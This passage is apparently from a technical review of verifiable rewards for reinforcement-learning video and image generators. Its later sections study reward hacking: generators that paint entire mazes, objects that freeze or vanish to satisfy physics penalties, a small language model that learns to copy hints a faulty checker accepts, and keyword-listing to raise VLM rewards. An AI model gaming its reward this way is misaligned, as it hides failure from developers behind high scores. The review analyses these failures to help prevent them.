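Each part of a dense reward gives the generator another way to score without solving the puzzle. An untouched FlowFree board still has all its endpoints, so a clip in which nothing happens gets at least 0.35. This does no harm while every clip in the group keeps its endpoints, because GRPO subtracts the reward they share. But with these weights, losing the endpoints lowers the reward by more than twice as much as drawing every path correctly raises it through the valid-paths term.

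The Sokoban reward has a more serious weakness, because a box that jumps onto its target makes only one of the 80 frame transitions in an 81-frame clip illegal. The next table assumes a level with three boxes and scores both parts of the reward as simple fractions. It also includes a stricter rule, a gate, which gives credit for boxes on targets only if every transition is legal.

| Clip | Boxes on targets | Legal transitions | Sum used by VideoRLVR | Product | Gate |
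|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes placed, one by an illegal jump | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Two boxes placed legally | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Player walks about, no box placed | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both the sum and the product rank the illegal jump above two boxes placed legally. Multiplying does not help because the jump barely lowers the legality score. The risk is realistic. Zhu and colleagues show a clip from an SFT model that takes a plausible but illegal shortcut instead of pushing the boxes. Such a clip would fail their success test, so a rising reward with a flat success rate would reveal the problem.

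The gate ranks these clips correctly. *AgenticGen* (2026), which trains a system to produce video advertisements, similarly sets a draft's whole reward to 0 if it fails a basic check. But a gate is useful only if a reasonable share of clips pass it. If nearly every Sokoban clip contains at least one illegal transition, nearly every reward is 0 and the generator again has nothing to learn from. Even when two requirements are well separated, a generator can satisfy both without solving the task. In Maze, for example, painting every corridor connects the start to the goal without crossing a wall.

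### Making success more common first

A developer can avoid some of these risks by starting from a generator that already solves the puzzles fairly often. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ViDecide* for the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles from VideoRLVR. They counted a clip as successful only if every transition was legal and the puzzle was solved at the end.

ViDecide's main change is to the order of generation. VideoRLVR denoises all the frames of a clip together, while ViDecide finishes one short segment before starting the next, so each move can depend on a board it has already generated. ViDecide also learns to produce a frame with a red border when the puzzle is finished. With supervised training alone, generating one step at a time raised success from 1.1% to 77.9% on FlowFree and from 50.8% to 83.0% on Sokoban.

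Zhang and colleagues also concentrated training on very noisy examples, in which the next board is hidden and the network has to infer it from the earlier ones. For example, their formula shifts a noise level of 0.5 to 0.91. Without this shift, FlowFree success was only 46.8%.

The Sokoban baseline of 50.8% is surprisingly high, since SFT on the same base model and puzzle set gave Zhu and colleagues only 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each puzzle, for more epochs and with the shift towards noisy examples, but they did not test how much each difference contributed. The gap between the baselines shows that success on Sokoban was rare partly because of the earlier supervised training.

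Zhang and colleagues then continued training their best models in several ways, rewarding only full success. They added 5,000 harder training puzzles for each game and tested on both the original puzzles and separate sets of hard ones.

| Further training | FlowFree | Sokoban | Hard FlowFree | Hard Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 83.0 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| More SFT on solver videos | 75.5 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 59.6 |
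| GRPO on whole clips | 72.9 | 80.6 | 47.0 | 45.4 |
| GRPO from the failed move | 73.0 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| SFT on the model's own successes | 83.2 | 90.1 | 50.2 | 61.6 |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 84.4 | 90.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 |

Corrective fine-tuning, the paper's own method, uses a checker to find where a clip first goes wrong, then regenerates the clip from a few steps earlier until it gets a successful continuation. At the point where the two versions separate, it trains the network to turn the noise that led to the bad move into the good move. It does this by mixing the successful segment with the noise from the failed segment and training the network to predict the flow-matching velocity between them.

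GRPO did not work here even though the model often succeeded. But training on the model's own successful clips, which uses the same pass-or-fail check, raised scores by more than 5 points on both original test sets. The check therefore provided useful information that GRPO did not use.

Zhang and colleagues blame the single reward per clip. A FlowFree clip with 30 correct moves and one mistake gets 0, so training discourages all 31 moves. But when they ran GRPO only on continuations from the failed move, it did no better, which suggests that sharing one reward across all the moves is not the whole problem. They also argue that even one segment contains so many values that a single score gives a noisy update. Poorly chosen GRPO settings could also be responsible, since GRPO did improve Maze with a pass-or-fail reward in VideoRLVR.

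VideoRLVR's dense rewards would not identify the illegal move, because they still combine into one number for the whole clip. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) provides a separate reward at every denoising step, which it calculates from the generator's prediction errors relative to those of a reference model. But in a generator that denoises all frames together, each step changes the whole clip rather than a single move in the puzzle, so a reward for that step cannot identify the illegal move either.

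Correcting individual moves gives more precise feedback, but the source of the corrections also matters. An exact solver can repair every failed FlowFree clip, including those for which the generator finds no successful continuation. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on the solver's corrections, FlowFree success was 48.2%, compared with 84.4% when they used the generator's own corrections. They attribute the difference to the solver's corrections being too unlike the clips the generator normally makes.

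## What can be measured in videos that have no single correct answer?

A program can check a maze path or a puzzle board against a known solution, but most prompts have no such solution. Many different clips could show a cup falling off a table, and nobody can list all the acceptable ones. In every acceptable clip, though, gravity accelerates the cup steadily and the table keeps its shape as the camera moves. A developer can measure and reward such properties. If a recording of the event exists, the developer can also measure how closely the generated clip matches it.

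A clip in which nothing moves passes many consistency tests. Comparing clips with a recording of the event rules out the still clip, but it treats one version of the event as the right answer and requires a recording for every training prompt.

### Steady acceleration

*What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NewtonRewards, which covers five kinds of motion: free fall, horizontal throws, parabolic throws, and sliding down or up a ramp. During each motion, the forces on the object stay constant, so its acceleration does too.

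To estimate velocity, they use RAFT, a frozen network that computes optical flow. If φₜ is the flow from frame t to the next frame, constant acceleration means that the flow changes by the same amount each time:

φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁ = 0

The left-hand side is called the residual, and the penalty is its square. The table applies the penalty to an object's downward movement, in pixels, over three successive frame intervals.

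| Motion | Movement | Residual | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with steady acceleration | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Floats down at constant speed | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerates upwards | −2, −4, −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stutters | 2, 6, 4 | −6 | 36 |
| Stutters at half the speed | 1, 3, 2 | −3 | 9 |
| Does not move | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty catches the stutter but not a cup that floats or falls upwards. Halving all the movement cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a generator can always reduce it by slowing things down. The penalty is zero when the object stays still or has vanished, because there is no flow.

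The formula may penalise correct motion. As written, it compares the flow at the same pixel in successive frames, even though the object moves between them. If a ball 6 pixels wide moves steadily by 10 pixels per frame, a pixel in its path has a flow of 0, then 10, then 0, which gives a residual of −20 and a penalty of 400. The free-fall clips last two seconds, but a fall from the maximum starting height of 1.5 metres takes only 0.55 seconds. If a clip shows the landing, the formula also penalises the abrupt but correct change of speed.

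To block the trivial solution of a motionless or missing object, Le and colleagues add a second reward. V-JEPA 2, a frozen video encoder, turns each frame into a list of features, and the reward falls as the squared distance between these features and those of a simulated clip of the same event grows. Le and colleagues call this mass conservation, arguing that an object's appearance reveals its material and therefore something about its mass. In practice, the reward keeps the generated clip close to a correct one. Their method therefore needs a reference clip, even though the constant-acceleration penalty alone does not.

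#### What the two rewards achieved

Le and colleagues simulated 50,000 training clips with a fixed camera and used them for SFT of Open-Sora v1.2, an open video generator. They then trained it further with the rewards as a loss, passing gradients through RAFT and V-JEPA 2 into the generator. The generator received a text prompt and the first four frames, which largely determined the rest of the motion. In the tests, a separate network, SAM 2, located the object in each frame, and a program compared the object's movement with the simulation. The last column shows the average improvement across the three errors shown and two measures of how well the object's outline matched.

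| Training after SFT | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1098 | 0.2792 | 3.32 | – |
| Optical flow matched to the simulation | 0.1042 | 0.2799 | 2.72 | 7.6% |
| Appearance reward alone | 0.1109 | 0.2793 | 3.33 | 0.3% |
| Acceleration penalty alone | 0.1055 | 0.2737 | 2.53 | 8.1% |
| Both | 0.0962 | 0.2628 | 3.04 | 9.8% |

Objects froze or vanished in the run that used the acceleration penalty alone. Its average speed fell by two thirds, from 0.102 to 0.034, yet it had the lowest acceleration error and an average gain of 8.1%. The test evidently doesn't penalise lost motion much. One likely reason is that acceleration error depends heavily on small jumps in the tracked position, and a still object has none.

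With both rewards, speed still fell by 30%, to 0.071. Le and colleagues describe this as meaningful motion, and the lower position and velocity errors partly support this description. But they do not report the average speed in the simulated clips, so it is unclear whether training corrected objects that moved too fast or slowed down objects that were already moving at the right speed.

The residuals do not fully fit the trivial-solution explanation either. If the run with only the penalty had stopped all motion, both its horizontal and vertical residuals should have approached zero. The vertical residual did fall sharply, but the horizontal one almost doubled, from 0.00051 to 0.00099, and the combined residual ended higher than in the run with both rewards. Disappearing objects could explain this, because their flow stops abruptly.

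The gains carried over to unfamiliar simulations, averaging 8.6% on 5,000 clips with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps. They were much weaker on 361 real videos of falling objects, averaging 4.2%. Most of that improvement came from the overlap between the generated and real objects, which rose from 0.020 to 0.024 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other four measures improved by only 1.1–2.4%.

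### Agreement between views

When a camera moves through a room, every frame should show the same room. In generated clips, walls often bend or furniture shifts as the viewpoint changes. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement between views and smooth camera movement.

An and colleagues score clips with a modified version of Any4D, a network that reconstructs moving three-dimensional scenes from video. For each frame, it predicts the camera's position and direction, the distance to every visible surface, and which parts of the scene are moving. They replaced its first layers with a small connector that accepts the generator's latents, so they do not have to decode each clip before scoring it during training. This cut the time to score a batch of four clips from 55 to 41 seconds.

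For camera movement, let vᵢ be the change in the camera's position between frames i and i + 1. Then

jitter = average of ‖vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁‖ / (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ₋₁‖)

A second jitter value does the same for rotation, and the reward is the average of 1/(1 + jitter) over the two. A camera that moves steadily has a jitter of 0, and one that reverses direction every frame has a jitter of 1.

If the camera moves half as fast throughout, the numerator and denominator both halve, so the jitter stays the same. Slowing down therefore doesn't improve the score, as it does with the acceleration penalty in NewtonRewards. A nearly still camera may score badly, because small errors in its estimated position would dominate the ratio.

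The second reward tests the geometry. A program combines the surface points from all frames into one cloud, leaving out anything that moves, and projects the cloud back into each view. If the scene is consistent, the distances in this projection match the distances predicted for that frame. The reward is minus the average error in the three worst views, so a few bad views lower it even when the rest are good. Leaving out moving parts lets the method work on scenes with people and animals, but the reward therefore doesn't test whether a walking dog keeps four legs.

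An and colleagues trained two sizes of Wan with GRPO, using groups of 64 clips, and tested them on 190 prompts for static scenes and 200 for scenes with complex motion. The main outside measure was epipolar error. In a rigid scene, a point's position in one frame restricts it to a line in another, and the error is how far matched points fall from their lines. The table gives results for the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2. Wins are the percentage of prompts for which VideoReward scored the tuned generator's clip higher for motion than the original's.

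| Training | Epipolar error | Motion wins, static scenes | Motion wins, moving scenes | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | – | – | 86.9 |
| SFT on real videos | 0.129 | 52.6 | 51.0 | 90.3 |
| Epipolar-DPO | 0.101 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| VideoGPA | 0.098 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 76.5 |
| VGGRPO | 0.093 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 84.2 |

Epipolar-DPO and VideoGPA are earlier methods that favor clips with consistent geometry but assume that nothing in the scene moves. Both lost more than ten points of dynamic degree, while VGGRPO lost less than three. One would expect this pattern if a geometry reward penalizes real movement. On the smaller Wan2.1, VGGRPO reduced epipolar error from 0.133 to 0.102, a slightly smaller reduction than Epipolar-DPO achieved.

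VGGRPO also produced less motion on the standard VBench prompts, where dynamic degree fell from 42.4 to 39.6. An and colleagues attribute this to less camera shake, since dynamic degree depends on total optical flow, which a steadier camera reduces. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring object motion separately from camera motion. The evidence for better geometry is stronger than the evidence for better video overall, because epipolar error comes from a classical geometric rule, while the wins on motion depend on a learned preference model.

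### Comparison with a recording

The navigation reward in the Wan-R1 study compares each generated clip with a video from a real robot that someone steered to the target. Liu and colleagues weight its three parts as follows:

reward = 0.5 · frame similarity + 0.2 · temporal order + 0.3 · endpoint match

Frame similarity is the average cosine similarity between the frozen image network's vectors for corresponding frames. Endpoint match is the average of two similarities, one between the first frames and one between the last frames. The generator receives the first frame as input, so the first-frame similarity should be nearly the same for every clip in a group and mostly cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The last frame, which shows whether the robot arrived, therefore has an effective weight of about 0.15, plus its small share in frame similarity.

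To score temporal order, a program calculates what share of the clip's total visual change has happened by each point. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the clip's shares and the recording's. If the recording has completed 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 of its change at four points, a still clip, which stays at 0, has an average difference of 0.625 and scores 0.375. A robot that turns the wrong way at the right pace can score 1.0. The temporal-order score therefore compares pace more than order, and detecting the wrong turn requires frame similarity.

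Target-Bench, the test for this task, uses real scenes filmed by a four-legged robot. Another network, VGGT, reconstructs the route implied by the generated clip, and the test compares it with the robot's route. Wan-R1 had the best overall score of three models. Its average distance from the correct route and its distance at the end were both about half those of the original Wan generator, though this includes any improvement from SFT. Liu and colleagues give these results only as a chart. They didn't train a navigation model on a judge's scores, so their evidence against judge models comes entirely from mazes.

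Prediction tasks allow a more direct comparison. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, such as what a robot's camera will see after the arm moves left. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a video world model that generates discrete tokens one after another, as a language model does, instead of removing noise from a whole clip. Ordinary training makes the correct tokens more likely. *RLVR-World* instead decodes the predicted tokens into frames and bases the reward on how close they are to the frames the robot's camera recorded.

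The table gives results for predictions several steps ahead. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. Lower values are better for all three measures, and the error values are scaled by 100.

| Model | Repeated predictions | Squared pixel error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 0.659 | 14.8 |
| Same model, repetitions rejected | 0.0% | 0.593 | 14.4 |
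| After reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 0.486 | 13.4 |
| After training with an added repetition penalty | 0.0% | 0.506 | 13.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, almost half the predictions suffered from repetition, a problem similar to still clips. Training on accuracy alone reduced this to a tenth of predictions, because copied frames do not match a scene that has changed. Removing repetitions from the original model's predictions improved LPIPS by only 0.4, compared with 1.4 for reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from better predictions. The explicit penalty eliminated repetition but made the predictions slightly less accurate. According to Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning took a few hundred updates, while the original training took hundreds of thousands.

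The result depends on knowing the robot's actions, which largely determine what happens next. With an open prompt, closeness to one recording would be a poor reward. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint ball on each side. Wu and colleagues note that training on squared error is known to make video models' predictions blurry.

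### Do these rewards count as verifiable?

Le and colleagues call NewtonRewards verifiable because a rule computes the result automatically. Anyone with the optical flow can repeat the calculation and get the same penalty, but the flow is a network's estimate, and repeating the calculation does not show whether that estimate is right.

A maze tracker can fail too, but a person can look at a frame and see whether it has found the ball. Errors in the estimated distance to a wall, or in the features of a frame, are much harder to notice. The networks that produce these measurements were also trained mostly on real or simulated footage, in which objects don't melt or merge. When objects do melt or merge in a generated clip, there may be no correct flow or depth to estimate, but the network still outputs values.

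NewtonRewards is more exposed to measurement errors than VGGRPO because it trains on gradients through the measuring network. As with reward models, these gradients can exploit the network's errors more directly than GRPO can. But VGGRPO would still reinforce a measurement error that some clips in a group happened to exploit.

Rewards for constant acceleration or consistent geometry test conditions that a good clip should meet, but a bad clip can meet them too, even when the measurement is perfect. An object can have constant acceleration and still fall at the wrong rate, or even move upwards, and a room with perfectly consistent geometry may be the wrong room. In a maze, by contrast, a path that matches the solution is enough to show that the maze is solved.

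Of the rewards and measures described here, squared pixel error against a recording is the most verifiable, because computing it requires no neural network. The others are measured proxies. Developers can still use them, but should check the results with a different measure from the one used in training. NewtonRewards trained with RAFT and V-JEPA 2 and tested with SAM 2, and VGGRPO was tested on epipolar error. Improvement on these separate measures is evidence that the clips themselves changed, at least in the respects the tests cover.

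### Are measures better than judge models?

Few experiments have compared such measures with judge models on the same clips. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) did so for the task of picking the most physically plausible clip from several candidates. Its method, which needs no further training, passes each frame through a frozen image encoder and treats the resulting vectors as points on a path. This path should be fairly smooth in a plausible video, while an object that jumps or disappears should cause a sudden bend or change of speed. The method measures the path's variation in speed, average turning angle, variation in angle, acceleration and deviation from a simple linear prediction.

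The test used PhysicsIQ, a benchmark of 198 real scenes. A generator made 16 candidate continuations of each scene, and a selector chose one. The benchmark then compared the location and timing of motion in the chosen continuation with those in the real one. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, served as a judge. It answered a yes-or-no question about physical plausibility, and the strength of its "yes" was the score. These are the results for MAGI-1 4.5B, a video generator.

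| Selector | PhysicsIQ score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.1 |
| GEOPHYS | 34.0 |
| Best possible choice | 40.2 |

GEOPHYS closed 71% of the gap between no selection and the best possible choice, and Qwen3-VL closed 53%. But some of the published figures were probably copied from one generator to another by mistake. MAGI-1 and two other generators have the same scores, to three decimal places, on all three measures of motion overlap, both without selection and with most of the selectors. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

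A separate test, in which the 24-billion-parameter MAGI-1 continued a video instead of a single picture, does not have this problem. GEOPHYS raised MAGI-1's score from 50.0 to 64.5, while Qwen3-VL raised it to about 55 and a selector based on V-JEPA 2, a learned video model, raised it to 62.3. This supports a real advantage for GEOPHYS over Qwen3-VL with that question, but the V-JEPA 2 selector came close.

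The detection results are harder to accept. In the IntPhys2 test, a system must pick the physically impossible video from a matched pair. GPT-4o was right 53.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 was right 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 96.4%. GEOPHYS scored between 58.8% and 61.7% with any one of its four encoders. Its accuracy rose to 77.5% with a majority vote and to 93.3% when it used the answer of the most confident encoder. If the four encoders made independent mistakes, at least one would be right about 98% of the time, so reaching 93.3% would require the most confident encoder to be right in almost all of those cases.

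Using GEOPHYS as a training reward would also be riskier than using it to choose among 16 clips. A still clip has no speed variation, acceleration or prediction error, so it would look almost perfectly plausible on those measures. There is already some sign of this problem in the selection results, where the selectors with higher PhysicsIQ scores tended to choose clips with a lower dynamic degree. Internò and colleagues interpret this as the removal of spurious motion. They also note that playing a video backwards traces the same path in reverse, so a glass that reassembles itself gets the same score as one that breaks. They describe GEOPHYS as a correlate of plausibility, which fits the evidence better than calling it a test of physics.

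#### Turning a prompt into separate checks

A single measure covers only a small part of most prompts, so *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines many measures. A language model first turns the prompt into separate obligations, without seeing the video. If the prompt describes a ball that bounces on the floor and then hits a wall, the video must contain a ball and a wall, both contacts must happen, and the floor contact must come first. The model also specifies how to check each obligation.

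Specialised networks then track objects, estimate depth, read writing or detect sounds. Eleven measurements use the tracks, for example to find how far an object moved in multiples of its own radius or how close two objects came to each other. VeriPhy combines the results using fixed rules. It judges a clip implausible if the evidence contradicts any obligation, plausible if the evidence supports every obligation, and otherwise abstains. A measurement returns no value if the object fills less than 1% of the frame or the track is too short, because the number would be unreliable.

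Xu and colleagues tested this on 149 generated clips in which a human annotator had marked 304 defects. VeriPhy found 228 of them, or 75%. An earlier evaluator, which prompts the vision-language model with one yes-or-no question per obligation, found 164, or 54%, on the same clips with the same model. But a single ordinary prompt to that model found 222, only six fewer than VeriPhy. The comparison shows that asking separate yes-or-no questions worked badly, but it gives almost no evidence that measurements find more defects than a well-prompted judge.

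Even the small lead could come from VeriPhy's design, which includes a stronger model that rechecks obligations the first model passed and can change them to contradicted. This reviewer never changes a contradiction to a pass, so it can only increase the number of defects found, along with the number of false alarms. The test counted only defects found, so its results do not show how often VeriPhy rejected something correct. Xu and colleagues also developed the system on these clips, and they present the results as a description of the system, not as evidence of how it would perform on new clips.

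VeriPhy's clearer advantage is that it keeps the evidence for each decision, such as the two time intervals that show which contact came first. A developer can look at the frames and find out which measurement failed, which a judge's single score does not allow. Nobody has yet trained a generator on VeriPhy's decisions. Doing so would require choosing a reward value for abstentions. If an unmeasurable obligation were penalized less than a contradicted one, the generator could raise its reward by making a badly moving object too small to track.

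## When are verifiable rewards hacked too?

A rule-based verifier removes some of the errors of a reward model. It gives the same clip the same score every time, and it has no training data for the generator's clips to drift away from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the broader claim, almost without qualification, that such a verifier removes a reward model's errors. But training can exploit any gap between the reward and the developer's aim, and a rule can leave such a gap even when a program applies it perfectly. In NewtonRewards, for example, an object that never moved satisfied the acceleration penalty.

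### A maze with every corridor painted

The maze reward in VideoRLVR multiplies connectivity by wall consistency, so a clip scores the maximum if the drawn path connects the start to the goal and crosses no wall. Zhu and colleagues used this reward to train two generators from the same SFT model, one with a KL penalty of 0.04 and one without. Early in training, the generator without the penalty painted every corridor in the maze and earned the maximum reward.

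The published evidence is a single example, with no count of how many clips looked like this and no results from later in the run. The reward would not have helped the generator recover. If all 16 clips in a group show fully painted mazes, they all get the maximum score and every advantage is zero. A correct path in the group would not change this, because it can't score higher.

The test for success has the same weakness. It requires only a connected path between the markers that respects the walls, so a fully painted maze would count as solved. The 72.2% success rate of the generator trained with the penalty could therefore include fully painted mazes, but those would have low precision. If a maze has 100 corridor cells and the correct path uses 30, painting all 100 gives 100% recall but only 30% precision. The generator's precision was 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for the SFT model, so it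 did not often paint whole mazes.

A stricter rule would also have caught this. The shortest path is available from the planner that built the maze, so the reward could be multiplied by the share of painted cells that lie on that path. The path reward in the Wan-R1 study is strict in this way. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty in that study, exact match was 62.5%, slightly above the 61.1% they got with their usual penalty. The painted maze therefore probably required both a loose rule and no KL penalty, although the two projects also differed in other training settings.

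### When right and wrong answers earn the same reward

A painted maze and a correct path can both earn the maximum reward, so the reward does not favor either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) examined how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in this situation. Their main experiment used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B.

The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. If the correct answer was 83506, for example, the hint might be 11106, and copying it would earn full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% were answers that it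 rejected.

After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had almost completely switched to wrong answers that the checker accepted, even though these never received a higher reward than correct ones.

#### Why the errors can win

Moya and colleagues explain this with a model of training in very small, exact steps. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. If p is the share of all answers that it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

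correctness = p · (1 − q)

Training raises p. Correctness falls only if q rises fast enough to outweigh this.

To find out when q rises, they compare three directions in which training could move the network's weights. The directions s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The log of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers then grows at the rate

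p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The second term in the brackets is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible answers, one of each kind. Training can adjust their probabilities separately through a softmax. The first term is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so accepted errors become more likely relative to correct answers whenever they make up more than half of the accepted answers. The table shows such a case, starting from 20% correct answers and 30% accepted errors.

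| Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 84.4 | 28.1 | 56.3 |
| 94.5 | 25.8 | 68.7 |
| 99.4 | 14.2 | 85.2 |

The share of correct answers rises at first, because correct answers and accepted errors both replace rejected answers, and then it falls. If correct answers start at 30% and accepted errors at 20%, the last two columns swap and correct answers come to dominate. Both receive the same reward, but the more common answer is reinforced more often.

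When a network's answers share weights, errors can take over even if they start as a minority of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues simulated a one-step choice problem in which the checker initially accepted two thirds of the answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the digit task, copying probably took over because it is one simple behavior that works for every prompt, while the correct answer requires several separate replacements.

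A KL penalty changes this because, at the optimum of the penalised objective, two outputs with equal rewards have the same relative probability as in the reference model. If the SFT model almost never paints a whole maze, the model at that optimum will almost never do so either. But the penalty cannot remove errors that the reference model already makes often.

#### What audits add

More detailed records of the same training run do not solve the problem either. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The rewards, updates and gradients are identical in both, so no method that relies only on them can tell the cases apart. Such a method also cannot guarantee that a change to training will reduce errors without reducing correct answers, because the change would have the opposite effect if the labels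 were reversed.

Someone who knows what the task requires can rule out one of the two cases. For example, a developer who watches a clip of a painted maze can see immediately that it is not a solution. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit and use the results to correct training. They calculate the weight change that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would affect how quickly acceptance rises. Acceptance is the sum of correct answers and accepted errors, so any probability taken from the errors goes to correct answers.

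With this correction, correctness on the digit task reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of an audit. The audits were always right and took almost no effort because the full answer was known, but a developer who had that answer could use it as the reward instead. Audits are more useful where a thorough check is too slow or expensive to apply to every output. VideoRLVR produced 16 clips for each of 30,000 puzzles. At its starting success rates, auditing a quarter of the accepted clips would mean checking nearly 30,000, far too many for most teams to do by hand.

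### Damage to what the rule does not measure

A generator can also satisfy the task's rule while damaging something else in the clip. Liu and colleagues included maze fidelity in the Wan-R1 reward because a generator might alter the maze in later frames, for example by removing walls. They call this visual cheating, but they do not report a run in which it happens or measure how often it occurs without the fidelity term.

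The path score depends on whether the ball follows the known solution, not on the walls. Removing a wall therefore doesn't directly raise the score, but training can let the walls change if this makes the right path easier to draw. Fidelity is the only part of the reward that discourages such changes. The table gives it as a percentage before and after reinforcement learning.

| Maze type | SFT model | Wan-R1 |
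|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| Irregular | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| 3D | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Trapfield | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Sokoban | 94.1 | 73.0 |

Fidelity held steady or improved in four types of maze but fell by 21.1 points in Sokoban. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop and write that it needs further investigation. Pushing a box legitimately changes some pixels, but one box is unlikely to cover a fifth of the board.

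The weights in the reward may explain this. Exact match in Sokoban rose by 26.4 points, which adds 0.079 to the average reward at a weight of 0.3. Precision rose by 2.6 points, which adds 0.013 at a weight of 0.5. The loss of fidelity subtracts only 0.042 at a weight of 0.2, so the total still rises by about 0.05. These are averages over test mazes, while GRPO compares clips of a single maze, so they show only that the total reward can rise while fidelity falls. The run may not have used the fidelity term at all, since the study's labels are inconsistent on this point.

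#### Counting objects and spelling words

Liu and colleagues used two rule-based rewards for images in the Flow-GRPO experiments. The first scores how many of the requested objects appear:

counting reward = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

If the prompt asks for four cats and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, the generator gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. The second reward scores the writing on a sign:

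text reward = max(1 − edits needed / characters requested, 0)

A sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" needs one edit out of four characters, so it also gets 0.75. Neither formula measures whether the cats have the right number of legs or the sign stands in a believable street.

With a KL penalty, training raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, from 63% to 95%, and raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Four measures of image quality stayed about the same. Without the penalty, the generator reached a similarly high reward in less training, but image quality fell. When Liu and colleagues trained on the preference model PickScore without the penalty, image quality did not fall, but the images became much less varied.

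The steady quality scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four come from learned models, and three of those models missed many deformities in the test by Hong and colleagues. A generator could produce the correct number of cats but give them extra limbs without changing these scores much.

#### An exact measure of the wrong thing

Even a measurement with no error, such as file size, can make a bad reward. Black and colleagues trained an image generator to produce images with the largest possible file size after JPEG compression. The images all had the same number of pixels, so their file size depended only on how well they compressed. The scoring used no neural network, and anyone could repeat it exactly.

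Black and colleagues demonstrated their training method by rewarding an image generator for producing larger JPEG files. JPEG uses less space for smooth areas, so fine detail makes a file larger. With enough training, the generator stopped drawing anything recognisable and produced noise, which compresses worse than any picture. The generator succeeded at its task, because file size was not meant to measure quality. The same result would have been reward hacking if a developer had used file size to encourage detailed pictures.

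### Checks that misread the output

A check added to bring a rule closer to its aim can create a new mismatch if it scores the model's output incorrectly. Yao and colleagues tested this by comparing three rewards for models that answer questions about images and should refuse harmful requests. The first scored only whether the model refused when it should. The second also compared the words in the answer with a reference answer. The third added a check for visual evidence, which rewarded naming objects on a list made for each image and penalized words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

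The table gives the percentage of answers that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Refusal only | With reference answer | With keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Comparing the words with a reference answer reduced hacking at every size. The keyword check then raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points. The test had 320 questions, so each change is about one standard error or less, but all four were increases.

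A model might learn to list objects because the formulas reward it for doing so. Suppose an answer names none of the 16 objects on the list and has ten content words, four of which appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. Adding ten of the listed objects raises the evidence credit by 0.59. It also reduces the penalty for unsupported words by 0.32, because they now make up a smaller share of the answer. The extra length lowers the reward by only 0.10, so the model gains about 0.8 without describing the image any further. For comparison, answering a harmless question instead of refusing it raises the same reward by 1.25.

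Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with a judge model that assessed whether the answer's claims matched the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. The task changed along with the method of checking, although they describe the method as the only difference. The judge was tested on questions about charts, and the keyword check on questions about safety. The same model also served as the judge during training and later counted the hacking, which could have made the result look better than it was.

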